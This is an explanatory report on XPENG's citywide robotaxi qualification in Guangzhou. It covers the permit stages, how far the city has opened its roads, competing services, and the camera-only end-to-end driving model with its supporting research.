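In 2023, the national government started a pilot that combined product admission with automated driving. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft notice, *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知（征求意见稿）*, covered Level 3 and Level 4 models ready for mass production. A model had to pass the admission trial before it could drive on a limited set of public roads in a pilot city.

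The examination covers the manufacturer's organisation in detail. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's guide to the pilot, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, requires a carmaker to have a dedicated design department and full-time teams for several kinds of safety. One team deals with faults, such as a failed steering motor. Another deals with mistakes by a system working as designed, such as a camera system that takes a white lorry for the sky. Others cover hacking, data protection and software updates. The guide also sets requirements for the organisation that will use the cars, and rules for suspending or leaving the trial.

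In June 2024 four ministries chose the first nine groups for the national pilot. According to the city's white paper, Guangzhou's group consists of the carmaker GAC and 广州祺宸科技, the company that uses the cars. XPENG is not in the group, and its October qualification is a local permit that doesn't add it to the national pilot.

EVMagz reported that in December 2025, national regulators issued China's first Level 3 permits for ordinary passenger cars, allowing a Changan model and an Arcfox model to drive on specified routes.

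An ordinary ride-hailing service in China needs separate licences for the platform, each car and each driver. A car without a driver can't meet the last requirement, which is one reason cities need a special category for robotaxis.

Approval for demonstration operation may not replace all the usual transport qualifications. Hangzhou's draft requires applicants to have these qualifications or a partner that does. It is unclear whether Guangzhou requires this too. If so, XPENG would need a ride-hailing licence, or a partner with one, in addition to the October qualification. XPENG hasn't said which licences YOYO uses.

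### XPENG's permits since 2022

XPENG has been through the early stages in Guangzhou more than once:

| Date | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Road permit for the G9, after a closed-course test in 31 scenarios | Road testing |
| 2023 | Permit to test with passengers in Huangpu | Passenger trial |
| January 2026 | Permit for the GX robotaxi, after a closed-course test | Road testing |
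| May 2026 | First production robotaxi | Manufacturing |
| July 2026 | Rides for employees | Internal trial |
| August 2026 | Permit for an empty driver's seat | Remote testing |
| October 2026 | Citywide qualification | Demonstration operation |

The G9 is an electric SUV that XPENG was selling to the public. XPENG told CnEVPost (2022) that the G9 received its permit on 31 October 2022 and was the first unmodified production car to qualify for automated driving tests on designated public roads in China. Other companies usually fitted extra sensors and computers to existing cars. XPENG hoped that using an unmodified car would make robotaxis cheaper, and it is taking the same approach with the GX.

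XPENG wanted to start a robotaxi service in 2023, and the Huangpu permit allowed it to test with passengers that year, but it does not seem to have opened a service to the public. XPENG gave no prominent explanation, and when it returned to robotaxis in November 2025, it presented them as a new business.

The new car had to start again with a closed-course test, which makes sense because a test of the G9 can't show how a different car with different software behaves. But XPENG's staff had presumably learned from the first attempt how to prepare an application and what the bureaus wanted to see.

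XPENG counts eleven months to the October qualification, which is a fair measure of the GX project. But the qualification came five days short of four years after the G9's permit in the earlier attempt. That is closer to how long XPENG has been trying to start a robotaxi service in Guangzhou.

XPENG obtained the GX's road permit in January 2026, as XPENG (2026) later confirmed, but did not make its main announcement until 2 March. Internet Info Agency reported that one of the company's directors had already mentioned the permit and the closed-course test with her campus video on 26 February. Given the delay between the permit and the announcement, "recently" in XPENG's October statement could mean that the city granted the qualification some weeks before 26 October.

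The first production robotaxi left the production line on 18 May, so the cars on the road between January and then must have been pre-production cars. XPENG set up a separate robotaxi unit in March and expected to begin pilot operations in the second half of the year, according to Future Transport News. It had the necessary permission by October.

The employee rides in July came before both the remote-testing permit and the announced qualification. They may have taken place under the road-testing permit, if the city counted employees as test staff, or they may have needed a passenger permit that XPENG did not announce. If XPENG could previously carry only its own employees, the October qualification opened the service to outsiders. If it could already carry other passengers, the qualification mainly gave it the right to run a business and a larger area. XPENG has not said when the first outsider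 rode with an invitation code.

Commercial operation is a later stage, and XPENG has not announced an application for it. A draft plan for the local car industry, 广州市工业和信息化局's *关于促进汽车产业加快发展的意见（征求意见稿）*, set a target of 10,000 automated vehicles in commercial operation by 2027, with the whole city open to them.

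## What "citywide" covers

According to XPENG, the October qualification lets it run YOYO across the whole of Guangzhou. "The whole of Guangzhou" could mean any of four areas. The municipality is everything inside the city's administrative border. The opened roads are the public roads where the city lets automated vehicles drive. The permit area is where a particular company may operate, and the service area is where its passengers can book a ride.

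The municipality is by far the largest. Guangzhou has eleven districts and covers about 7,400 square kilometres, nearly five times the area of Greater London. Much of that land isn't urban. Forest covers about 42% of it, according to 广州市人民政府's *广州市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the city's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

### A trip from Huangpu to Nansha

Huangpu, in the east of the city, and Nansha, about an hour's drive to the south, are both districts of Guangzhou. A trip from an office in Huangpu to a ferry in Nansha could therefore take place entirely within the municipality.

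The car also needs opened roads along its whole route. Both districts have large continuous areas of them, according to 新华网's *广州发布第三批示范应用场景目录！覆盖智能网联全赛道场景* (2026), but one unopened bridge between those areas could force a long detour or make the trip impossible. The Nansha Port Expressway would probably help, since China Daily reported that the city had opened its full length by August 2024. XPENG's software must also be able to handle expressways, which depends on its operational design domain rather than on the city.

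A company with a permit for Nansha alone couldn't pick the engineer up in Huangpu. XPENG could if its permit is as broad as the company says, but it would also have to offer the trip. If its service area includes Huangpu but not Nansha, the engineer won't be able to book a ride to Nansha in the app. If it includes both as separate zones, rides between them may still be unavailable.

XPENG plans to improve its pick-up and drop-off points and the links between areas as the service grows, the *Guangzhou Daily* reported, so both evidently still need work. An engineer with an invitation code could therefore be well inside the permit area and still be unable to order a car.

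XPENG hasn't explained whether its "citywide" permit area includes every street in the municipality or only the opened roads. The opened roads are much more likely, because other cities limit demonstration operation to designated roads, and XPENG's own remote-testing permit from August is for designated roads too. In July 2026, Guangzhou's opened roads reached only eight of the eleven districts, plus the economic zone around the airport. Unless the city opened roads in the other three districts by October, a permit for the opened roads would exclude parts of Guangzhou entirely.

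### How Guangzhou opened its roads

Automated test vehicles first drove on Guangzhou's open roads in 2017, according to 夏 (2026) in *场景供给再扩容，覆盖全赛道！广州加速冲刺万亿“智车之城”*. Huangpu and Nansha, the first mixed-traffic pilot zones of 2021, opened their roads differently.

Huangpu added test roads in batches, including 55 in January 2022. By then, WeRide, a robotaxi company, had carried more than 180,000 passengers there in two years. Baidu had over 100 automated vehicles in the district, though these included buses, street sweepers and delivery vans, according to China Daily's *Huangpu to open 55 additional roads for ICV testing*. The vehicles were concentrated in two technology parks and on two islands, so testing in Huangpu did not cover the whole district.

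Nansha was the first district in Guangzhou to open all of its test roads. GMT8 Press' *Guangdong* (2026) reported that it also became the city's first pilot area for commercial operation without drivers. A company with permission for the whole of Nansha therefore has "full-area" access, but only to one district.

By August 2024 the city had opened 827 roads in six districts, with a one-way length of about 1,666 kilometres. One-way length counts each street once, even if cars can drive on it in both directions. The latest figures, which the city's industry bureau supplied in July 2026, are 1,375 roads and about 2,662 kilometres, an increase in length of about 60% in just under two years. The opened roads average only about two kilometres, so many of them must be sections of longer streets.

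The bureau also counts ten expressways and other fast roads, with a one-way length of 263 kilometres. It is unclear whether the larger total includes them. A robotaxi needs these roads for most long trips between districts.

Guangzhou has not published what share of the city its 2,662 kilometres of opened road cover, but Shanghai's figures allow a crude estimate. At the end of 2025, Shanghai had opened 5,239 kilometres, which covered about a third of its area, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). If Guangzhou's opened roads are equally dense and both cities count length in the same way, they cover roughly a seventh of the municipality. This share understates how useful the roads are, because the municipality includes forest, where few people want a taxi. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the roads to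 cover the whole city.

### Grades, hours and gaps

XPENG's August permit for remote testing covered roads of grades 1, 2 and 3, but neither XPENG nor the bureau, in its July figures, explains how the grades differ. Such rankings normally reflect how difficult or risky a road is, so that a company can start with the easier ones. In the July figures, the bureau refers to "grade 3 ordinary roads" (三级一般道路), which suggests that grade 3 roads are normal streets rather than expressways.

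XPENG has not said which grades of road the October qualification covers. If it excludes expressways, XPENG could still truthfully call it citywide, but the engineer's trip to Nansha could easily take twice as long.

A road may also be open to robotaxis only at certain times. In February 2025, Pony.ai began demonstration operation on four routes connecting five places, including Baiyun Airport and Guangzhou South Railway Station. Qiu reported that the cars ran from 10 am to 3 pm and from 7:30 pm to 9:30 pm. Those times avoid both rush hours. Either Pony.ai or the city may have set them, and Pony.ai may have extended them since. If the city set them, XPENG could face a similar limit on the same roads.

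Cities sometimes keep certain roads closed within an area that is otherwise open. Shanghai has opened roads across its Pudong district but kept some closed in Lujiazui, the crowded financial centre. Guangzhou's July figures don't list which roads remain closed, so it isn't clear whether the old city centre has similar closures.

### The 2027 target that the city dropped

A permit for all opened roads becomes more useful as Guangzhou opens more of them. In its 2025 draft plan for the car industry, the city's industry bureau still aimed to finish opening roads and have 10,000 automated vehicles in commercial operation by 2027.

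The three-year action plan that the city government adopted in June 2025 includes neither target. 广州市人民政府's *广州:建设氢燃料电池汽车示范区,前5000辆购买方补贴不超4万元/台* (2025) reproduces the plan in full. It is evidently the final version of the draft, because both texts repeal the same 2020 policy document. The adopted plan commits the city only to moving "gradually" (逐步) towards operation across districts and the opening of the whole city, and it sets no date or fleet size.

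Another change to the draft supports this reading. The bureau had proposed that by 2027 more than 80% of new cars have at least Level 2 automation and more than 20% have at least Level 3. The city raised the Level 2 target to 90% and dropped the Level 3 target. It seems to have become more confident about driver assistance and less willing to promise automated driving, though it gave no reasons.

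The fleet target would have been very hard to reach anyway. By July 2026 Guangzhou had 966 vehicles in testing and demonstration operation, including buses, street sweepers and heavy lorries. To reach 10,000 by the end of 2027, the city would have needed to expand its fleet tenfold in about eighteen months and move all of it into commercial operation.

Under the adopted plan, the city pays 30% of the cost of closed-course tests and vehicle certification, up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) per vehicle. It also offers up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) for an automated vehicle model once at least 1,000 are in use and the model meets other conditions. XPENG builds its robotaxis in Guangzhou and could presumably apply for both, so it has a financial reason to deploy many cars even if the service loses money at first.

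The car industry section of the five-year plan, which the city's legislature approved in January 2026, calls for leading companies to develop and promote advanced automated driving, and for more uses of the technology. The section doesn't repeat the old targets, and gives no number of vehicles or date for opening the city. XPENG's citywide qualification fits this gradual policy, but it can't be evidence that Guangzhou is on schedule for full opening in 2027, because the city no longer has such a schedule.

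### Are other companies' permits only local?

Zheng contrasts XPENG's citywide qualification with the local testing permits that most companies hold. The two differ in both the size of the area and the stage of the permit. A company could have a larger testing area than its rivals and still hold an earlier-stage permit.

The claim is probably true of "most companies". Twenty companies had tested automated vehicles in Guangzhou by July 2026, and a company that sweeps streets or moves containers around a port has little use for a citywide permit. But XPENG's real competitors are the few that carry passengers, and the claim is much harder to check for them. News reports usually give the area where people can book a car, so a company with a wide permit and a small service area looks local, as XPENG would have in October.

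Pony.ai's February 2025 routes already crossed several districts, and it charged fares on them. According to Qiu, it was then the only company with approval for a demonstration line of this kind in Guangzhou. That approval came twenty months before XPENG's announcement. It was wider than a local testing permit but much narrower than permission to drive anywhere, since passengers could travel only between five fixed places.

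Toyota's first mass-produced electric robotaxi started demonstration operation in Guangzhou on 16 November 2026, three weeks after XPENG's announcement. Pony.ai provides the driving system and runs the service, beginning in Nansha, according to 界面's *丰田Robotaxi业务进入示范运营阶段* (2026). It is unclear from this description whether the permit covers only Nansha or the companies chose to start there.

XPENG may be the first company with a citywide robotaxi qualification, or one of several. 郑 stops short of calling it the first, and the other companies' permits would have to be public to determine whether it is.

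### What the other robotaxi companies offer

The services are easier to compare than the permits, although some of the information is old. A dash in the table means the company's position in Guangzhou on that point is unclear.

| Company | Known area in Guangzhou | Staff in the car | Fares | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Nansha; routes to the centre, airport and South Station (2025) | None in Nansha since January 2024 | Yes | 1,975 in all cities (mid-2026) |
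| WeRide | Huangpu (2022) | – | – | 1,800 worldwide (July 2026) |
| Baidu Apollo Go | In the city since July 2024 | – | – | – |
| Didi | Huangpu (March 2026) | None in tests since late 2025 | – | – |
| OnTime | – | – | – | – |
| XPENG | Part of the city, by invitation | Probably a safety operator | 1 yuan in tests | – |

Pony.ai has the longest documented record of driverless service in Guangzhou. When it began charging for driverless rides in Nansha in January 2024, passengers could order a car between 8 am and 10:30 pm, GDToday reported. Its permit there covered a single district, but passengers could ride without an employee in the car, which XPENG's passengers still can't count on.

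Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, has also gone further than XPENG in this respect. Since the last quarter of 2025 it has run round-the-clock passenger tests in Guangzhou with what it calls "fully unmanned" cars, according to 龚 (2026), in *科技广州新观察*. By March 2026 people in Huangpu could get an automated car through the ordinary Didi app. The app chooses between automated cars and human drivers, so Didi needs a citywide robotaxi permit less than XPENG, which has no drivers of its own. Didi can send a robotaxi for a short trip within Huangpu and a human driver for a trip to Nansha.

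OnTime could do the same because it also runs an ordinary ride-hailing service. Its backers include the carmaker GAC and the internet company Tencent. A photograph in 新华网's July report shows one of its automated ride-hailing cars, but the report doesn't say where passengers could use it or how many such cars the company had.

The fleet figures come from a Hualong Securities brokerage report, summarised in 观点新媒体's *华龙证券发布Robotaxi研报 小鹏获批广州全域L4级示范运营* (2026). They are company-wide totals, so they are of little use for judging fleet sizes in Guangzhou. Pony.ai and WeRide together had almost 3,800 robotaxis, while Guangzhou had 966 automated vehicles of every kind. Even if all 966 had belonged to the two companies, three quarters of their robotaxis would have been elsewhere.

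According to the same report, WeRide's cars in China peaked at 28 orders per car per day in the second quarter of 2026. XPENG's entire test fleet averaged about that many rides a day before October. Its passengers were employees, so this isn't a fair test of demand for YOYO, but it shows how small the service was when XPENG received its citywide permit.

Another prospective competitor, Hello, best known for shared bicycles, delivered its own robotaxi in Huadu district on 24 July 2026 and started mass production. Hello planned to put the first cars into service in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, among other cities, according to 新闻日日睇's *新款自动驾驶出租车将在广州投放运营* (2026).

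### Across the city border

Guangzhou is part of the Greater Bay Area, which consists of Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong province. Many trips in the region cross a city border. Foshan, for instance, lies directly west of Guangzhou, and their built-up areas merge. A robotaxi that has to turn back at the border would inconvenience people who live nearby.

Local governments have begun to recognise one another's permits. The first agreement covered four areas: Nansha in Guangzhou, Qianhai and Bao'an in Shenzhen, and Hengqin, an island next to Macau. Once a company had registered and certified a car in one area, it could use the car on opened roads in the others, according to Feng's *Southern China to allow cross-city robotaxis as part of Greater Bay Area*. The agreement probably dates from 27 December 2024. A photo caption in the article gives the year as 2025, but the text says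 the agreement was signed on a Friday, which fits 2024.

Four companies joined that pilot: Pony.ai, Baidu's Apollo Go, OnTime's parent company Chenqi, and Cowa Robot, which makes automated cleaning and delivery vehicles as well as robotaxis. XPENG was not among them. Pony.ai expected the arrangement to help it reach airports and railway stations in other cities and send self-driving lorries between cities.

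In January 2026, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Foshan, Dongguan and Zhongshan began recognising one another's qualifications for road testing and demonstration application under a broader scheme, 夏 reported. The province's 2026 plan for improving the business environment also promotes the recognition of test results and licences between regions, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Recognising test results alone would save time, since a company wouldn't have to repeat the same closed-course test in every city.

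The six-city scheme may help XPENG to test the GX in Shenzhen or Foshan. It probably doesn't extend the October qualification, which is for demonstration operation, because the scheme as 夏 describes it covers only the two stages before that. Foshan can reasonably accept test results from Guangzhou, since a car that recognises pedestrians in one city will probably recognise them in the other. But a taxi service also needs pick-up points, staff to rescue stranded cars, and someone to answer to the local transport bureau, all of which XPENG would have to arrange again in Foshan.

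XPENG does not claim that its approval extends beyond Guangzhou. According to 凤凰网科技, the company presents Guangzhou as the place to gain experience before it offers its robotaxis to other cities and foreign markets. "Citywide" therefore means only within Guangzhou, at least until another city gives its own permission or the rules change.

The rules may change fairly soon, as Guangdong is drafting a provincial regulation to promote intelligent connected vehicles and has scheduled a hearing on it for 8 December 2026. XPENG, Pony.ai, WeRide and GAC are due to attend, according to 每经网's *多地出台智能网联汽车产业新政 加速布局L3、L4级高阶自动驾驶* (2026). The early coverage focuses on support for chips, sensors and driving software. It does not mention whether a company's permission to run a robotaxi service in one city could apply in another.

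## How the car drives with cameras and without detailed maps

XPENG wants its car to drive across Guangzhou using cameras and one large neural network, without lidar or a centimetre-accurate map of every road. Most public information about this design comes from XPENG's announcements and research papers by its engineers. The papers are more informative because they include tests, but XPENG hasn't said how closely the software in the YOYO cars follows them.

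### The GX and its four chips

The robotaxi is a version of the GX, a large electric SUV. Electrek put the price of the six-seat consumer version at $58,000 and reported that XPENG plans robotaxis with five, six and seven seats. Unlike Geely's EVA Cab and Tesla's Cybercab, the GX robotaxi has a steering wheel, so a safety operator can still drive it.

XPENG designed the car's four Turing chips, which together can perform 3,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Electrek compares this with 1,400 TOPS for the Nvidia chips in the EVA Cab and concludes that XPENG's car has about twice the computing headroom.

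Not all of that power goes into driving, though. According to CleanTechnica's *XPENG Drives Physical AI To Next Level* (2026), each chip provides 750 TOPS. The first drives the car, the second adds capacity, the third handles voice control and communication, and the fourth is a backup for when there is no driver. If that is right, the two driving chips provide 1,500 TOPS, about as much as the EVA Cab's whole computer. TOPS measures only peak arithmetic speed. Large models often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a chip with twice the TOPS may be far less than twice as fast.

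### What "pure vision" leaves out

XPENG said in its May release that the system uses neither lidar nor high-definition maps. It called the system a "pure vision solution" but did not mention radar or say how many cameras the car has. Notebookcheck took "pure vision" to mean that the car relies only on optical cameras, which goes further than XPENG's text.

Other companies have used similar terms loosely. The Ji Yue 01, from a brand under Geely, had a "vision-based" system, but InsideEVs reports that it also had a backup radar and used high-definition maps.

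*X-Foresight* (2026), a paper by XPENG's world-model team, used data recorded by cars with seven cameras. One fisheye camera and one narrow-angle camera faced forward, four covered the sides, and one faced backwards. The driving model received the cameras' images, text instructions and information about the car's own movement, but no radar or lidar data.

"Pure vision" therefore probably means that the main driving model uses only camera images. The robotaxi could still have radar for a separate emergency brake, or ultrasonic sensors for parking. NVIDIA's *Beyond Horsepower* lists five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, along with 14 cameras, on XPENG's earlier P7 sedan.

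### From the camera image to the steering

Self-driving software used to be mostly modular. In a modular system, a perception program finds the objects around the car, a prediction program estimates where they will go, and a planning program chooses a path. *FastDriveVLA*, a paper by Cao, Zhang and colleagues from Peking University and XPENG, points out that errors can spread from one module to the next. For example, if a cyclist swings out from behind a parked bus and the perception program mistakes the half-hidden cyclist for part of the bus, the planning program receives a list of objects that doesn't include the cyclist.

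An end-to-end model learns the whole driving task in one network. A barely visible wheel behind a bus can influence the braking even if no part of the system has labelled it "cyclist". But engineers can't easily find out why the car did or didn't brake, whereas in a modular system they can look at the list of detected objects.

XPENG's VLA 2.0 is an end-to-end vision-language-action model, a type that builds on a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes this broad knowledge as especially promising in rare or ambiguous situations. For example, a driving model may never have trained on a man carrying a mattress across the road, but the underlying network has probably learned what men and mattresses are from its earlier training.

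*X-Foresight* and *XCoT-VLA* (2026), by XPENG's foundation-model team, describe most of the path from image to movement. For the cyclist, it would go roughly like this:

1. The cameras record the street. XPENG's recordings have twelve images per second from each camera.
2. An image encoder cuts the images into patches and turns them into tokens, lists of numbers that the network can process.
3. The network combines these tokens with the car's speed, its recent path and the navigation instruction. It also has tokens from earlier images, which show that the cyclist is moving into the lane.
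4. It produces a plan for the next six seconds in 24 steps. Each step contains an acceleration and a change of direction.
5. The software adds the steps up into a path. If a car at 60 km/h brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it slows by almost 2 km/h in the first quarter of a second and moves about 4 metres.
6. Control software works out the steering angle and braking force needed to follow the path. The car normally completes only the beginning of the plan before newer images lead to a new one.

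*XCoT-VLA* uses flow matching for the fourth step. It starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them into a sensible sequence of movements. This suits driving because there is often more than one good plan, and flow matching can produce one of them instead of an average. The car could pass the cyclist on the left or wait behind, but the average of those two plans might hit the cyclist. CleanTechnica reports that XPENG's August 2026 software update also uses flow matching.

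That update also introduced X-Foresight to customers' cars. XPENG trains the network to predict both what the cameras will record next and how the car should move. To predict the next images of a cyclist beside a bus, the network has to learn something about how cyclists move. The system can predict up to 21 seconds ahead, but in customers' cars XPENG limits the prediction to six seconds and the memory to 30.

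XPENG's team trained the model on up to 280,000 hours of its own driving recordings, 87% of them urban. The full version failed the collision check in 0.191% of frames, about a sixth less often than a baseline model trained at the same scale, which failed in 0.228%. The average sideways difference between the planned path and the recorded one was 15.7 centimetres, compared with 16.8 for the baseline.

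These are real improvements, but a collision failure in this test means a bad plan for a single frame, so the rates can't be converted into crashes per kilometre. XPENG also chose the data, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

### Dropping the language step

XPENG says VLA 2.0 removes the "language-translation step" of traditional vision-language-action models. These models first put the scene into words, for example "a cyclist is coming out from behind the bus, so slow down and leave room". They then use those words to choose an action. *RT-VLA* (2026) explains that language helps a model understand the scene, follow instructions and give reasons that people can read. Using language is also slow, because the model generates the text one token at a time.

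*XCoT-VLA* reports that each additional token of explanation took 3.25 milliseconds to generate on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. An 80-token explanation took 279 to 307 milliseconds in total, depending on how much input the model had to read first. A car at 60 km/h travels about 5 metres in that time. XPENG's researchers allowed only 83.3 milliseconds, the interval between plans if the car makes twelve per second.

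They replaced the explanation with two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with meanings such as "decelerate", "prepare to turn right" or "yield to a hazard". Six tokens took 39 to 66 milliseconds. The calculation left out preparing the images and processing the finished path, and the robotaxi doesn't have an H100, so these figures don't show that the whole system would meet the limit in a car.

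The researchers also tested whether the short tokens improved the plans. They trained on about 3.6 million samples and compared four versions of the model: one with no reasoning step, one with long explanations, one with simpler compressed labels and one with the new tokens. On ordinary driving, the new tokens reduced the average forward error over six seconds from 1.65 to 1.32 metres. In lane changes, the sideways error at the end of the six seconds fell from 1.62 metres to 0.65 with the new tokens and 0.77 with long explanations.

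In this open-loop test, the model planned a path for recorded traffic, and the researchers measured how far that path was from the one the human driver took. Nobody in the recording could react to the model's plan, and a small early error couldn't put the car in a strange position a few seconds later, as it can on the road. The researchers acknowledge that the model has limited ability to negotiate with other road users and is sensitive to mistakes in perceiving traffic rules.

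The paper also reports a second lane-change test, with a warning not to compare it with the first. Oddly, the version without reasoning has the same errors in both tests to four decimal places. In the second test, the new tokens reduced the final sideways error only to 1.21 metres, or 1.11 metres with extra navigation data. The improvement may depend a lot on the training data or the choice of test drives.

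XPENG published this paper in August, three months after it announced that VLA 2.0 had no language step. The paper is consistent with that announcement if "language" means written explanations. But the results suggest that a model plans worse without any intermediate reasoning, and XPENG's researchers evidently thought a very short form of reasoning was worth restoring. The research models also use language in other ways. *X-Foresight* takes text instructions as input, and *XCoT-VLA* used explanations from several vision-language models to label its training data.

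### What 80 milliseconds is worth

XPENG says VLA 2.0 responds in under 80 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 80 milliseconds, compared with nearly 17 metres during a person's one-second reaction time. Braking on a dry road then takes about another 20 metres in either case.

This could be a large advantage over a human driver, but XPENG hasn't said when the 80 milliseconds begin and end. They may cover only the time from when an image reaches the computer to when the plan is finished. That would leave out the time the camera takes to record the image and the brakes take to build up pressure. The car may also need several images to recognise that the cyclist is pulling out, and at twelve images per second it travels another 1.4 metres for each extra image.

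In August XPENG announced that a new version had improved "end-to-end response speed" by 300%, according to Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Unveils Second-Gen VLA Model* (2026). If this means four times as fast as the May figure, the response time would be 20 milliseconds, and a car travelling at 60 km/h would respond another metre sooner. XPENG didn't publish the new time and may have used a different baseline.

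CleanTechnica attributes the speed-up to a method that processes images and produces the path continuously, instead of finishing one job before starting the next. A speed-up of this size is at least plausible, because independent research has found similar savings. *FlashDrive* (2026) divides the work of such a model into four stages (processing the images, reading the input, reasoning and producing the path) and addresses a different inefficiency in each. For example, consecutive images overlap heavily, so a model that processes each from scratch repeats most of its work. Together, the changes made the whole model run 4.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

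Beyond a certain point, a better response matters more than a faster one. A car that mistakes a cyclist for part of a bus will plan incorrectly, even if it responds in 20 milliseconds.

### Fitting a large model into a car

The robotaxi has to run its driving model on the chips on board, because sending data to a distant server and back would take too long. These chips draw power from the car's battery, and there are far fewer of them than the hundreds a network can use in a data centre. According to *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026), research on driving models has concentrated on what they can do and paid much less attention to running them efficiently on a car's hardware.

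XPENG uses two main methods to fit its model onto weaker computers. The first is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the large model's outputs. In the cyclist example, the large model might give a high score to slowing down, a lower one to passing on the left and almost none to continuing. The small model can learn more from these scores than from a recording that shows only what one driver did. However, it can hold less knowledge than the large model, and the losses are likely to appear in rare situations.

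The second method is token compression, which reduces the visual information the network has to process. XPENG helped develop one version, *FastDriveVLA*. Cao and colleagues trained a small additional network to score each image token by how much it contributes to reconstructing the foreground (people, roads, vehicles, signs and barriers). Tokens for the sky, buildings and roadside trees usually get low scores, and the system discards the lowest-scoring tokens before the main model plans a path.

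The researchers tested the method on 6,019 samples from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving. The full model used 3,249 image tokens and was on average 31.8 centimetres from the human driver's path over three seconds. With half the tokens, the error was 32.1 centimetres and the collision rate rose from 0.24% to 0.25%. They also tested a 75% cut, but went no further because driving is safety-critical. XPENG says the method reduces the computing load by a factor of 7.5, presumably with the 75% cut.

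This is good evidence that most of a street scene doesn't matter most of the time. It is weaker evidence about exceptions, such as a loose sheet of metal hanging from a building, which is part of the background until it falls. The test was also open-loop and used another group's model rather than VLA 2.0.

XPENG uses the full VLA 2.0 in the Ultra and Ultra SE versions of its cars and the distilled Lite model in Max versions with a single Turing chip, according to Leikeji. The robotaxi runs the full version, so it avoids what the Lite model loses in distillation. XPENG says the August version has 3.5 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as the previous one. It also claims 15 times as many as "industry-standard" models, but it doesn't give the parameter count or define the standard.

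### Why the missing map matters in a whole city

A high-definition map gives a robotaxi information that its sensors might miss. It can show where the lanes continue on the far side of a large junction, which traffic light applies to each lane, and where the stop line is when rain or a lorry hides it. The car can also compare the map with what its sensors detect to work out its position to within centimetres.

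The cost of detailed maps is mainly labour. Special vehicles have to survey every road, and somebody has to check the results and repeat the work when the road changes. An outdated map can be harmful, for example if roadworks have moved the lanes by two metres. Keeping maps current is manageable for a loop around a technology park, but much harder for all of Guangzhou's opened roads, especially as the city keeps opening more. An operator that depends on detailed maps has to survey a newly opened road before it can use it, while XPENG can, in principle, drive there straight away.

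The same advantage would apply in other cities. Future Transport-News says the system can expand to new regions "without extensive local mapping", and XPENG also mentions cross-border use. This is probably the best argument for the design, since XPENG wants to sell robotaxis to operators in many countries.

XPENG's car still needs an ordinary navigation map to locate a destination, such as the ferry in Nansha, and to choose the right exit. XPENG also has to choose good pick-up points, and the car must recognise local signs and bus lanes. Public evidence that the car can drive without a detailed map is limited. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the GX did so in XPENG's February campus video, but a campus is small and has slow traffic. XPENG hasn't published a comparison of how the car drives on roads it has used many times and on roads that are new to it.

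### Are cameras enough?

Lidar measures distance directly by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return, which is about two thirds of a microsecond for an object 100 metres away. Some robotaxis carry several lidars. According to NVIDIA, the fifth-generation car from the Chinese company AutoX had six, which together measured 15 million points per second, plus 28 cameras and radar.

A single camera image contains no measurement of distance. A small object nearby and a large one far away can look identical, and a 5% error in the estimated distance amounts to 4 metres at a range of 80 metres. *X-Mind* (2026), a paper by XPENG researchers, says that raw camera images "suffer heavily from scale variation, occlusion, and depth ambiguity".

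They think a network can learn to overcome this by using the known size of a car, the overlap between cameras and the way nearby objects shift faster than distant ones as the car moves. *X-Mind* also trains the network to draw a simple overhead sketch of the scene, with other vehicles and lanes at their correct distances, and to predict how the sketch will change. Engineers can look at the sketch too, which restores some of the transparency of a modular system.

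The researchers compared this model with three others on an eighth of XPENG's recordings. Without any prediction, the planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 1.30 metres in the forward direction and 24 centimetres to the side. With the sketch, the errors fell to 1.18 metres and 18 centimetres, and the model needed only a tenth more computing. Predicting full image features instead required 22 times as much computing and gave worse plans than the sketch.

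The sketch clearly helps, but the test doesn't show that cameras measure distance well enough. It measures error as the difference between the model's plan and what a human driver did, so a plan can be a metre off simply because it is a little slower. To find out what XPENG loses without lidar, the researchers would have to train a similar model with lidar and compare the two, which none of XPENG's papers does.

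Darkness and glare are problems for cameras because cameras depend on outside light, while lidar emits its own. Low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out part of an image, and a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may hardly appear in it. XPENG has tried to solve this with better image sensors. TechNode (2024) reported that the company's P7+ sedan would be the first car to use LOFIC sensors. Each pixel has extra storage for the electric charge that bright light produces, so the sensor can record a headlight and the dim pavement beside it in the same image. This should help considerably with glare but can't help much where there is almost no light to record. XPENG hasn't said whether the robotaxi has these sensors.

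Rain impairs lidar as well as cameras, because drops scatter the laser pulses and blur the camera lens. Radar copes best. According to NVIDIA, the forward radar on XPENG's old P7 had a range of 200 metres, even through rain, fog and haze. If the robotaxi has no radar, its main protection in a summer storm is to slow down or stop. That may be safe, but it would disrupt service in the rain, when passengers most want taxis.

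An engineer's main objection would probably be that extra cameras and computers share the same weaknesses, such as spray on every lens or a network that has not been trained to recognise an overturned lorry. Lidar detects a solid obstacle without having to identify it. Supporters of camera-only driving reply that a second kind of sensor creates its own difficulty, because the software has to choose between conflicting readings and a wrong choice can make the car brake hard for nothing. This is a fair point about everyday driving, but a less convincing reason to have no independent check in a car with nobody at the wheel.

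Cost is a weaker argument for using cameras instead of lidar than it used to be. InsideEVs cites Tesla's view that lidar is too expensive and that cameras are simpler and easier to use across a large fleet. But a basic car lidar now costs a few hundred dollars in China. If a robotaxi gave 20 rides a day for five years, $2,000 worth of lidars would add less than six cents to the cost of each ride.

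The saving from leaving out lidar matters more in XPENG's consumer cars than in its robotaxis. Even one $200 lidar in each car it delivered in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $24 million. XPENG wants its robotaxis and consumer cars to share hardware and data, so it has a reason to leave lidar out of both. Adding lidar to the robotaxi would also require new training data, because XPENG's model learned from camera recordings.

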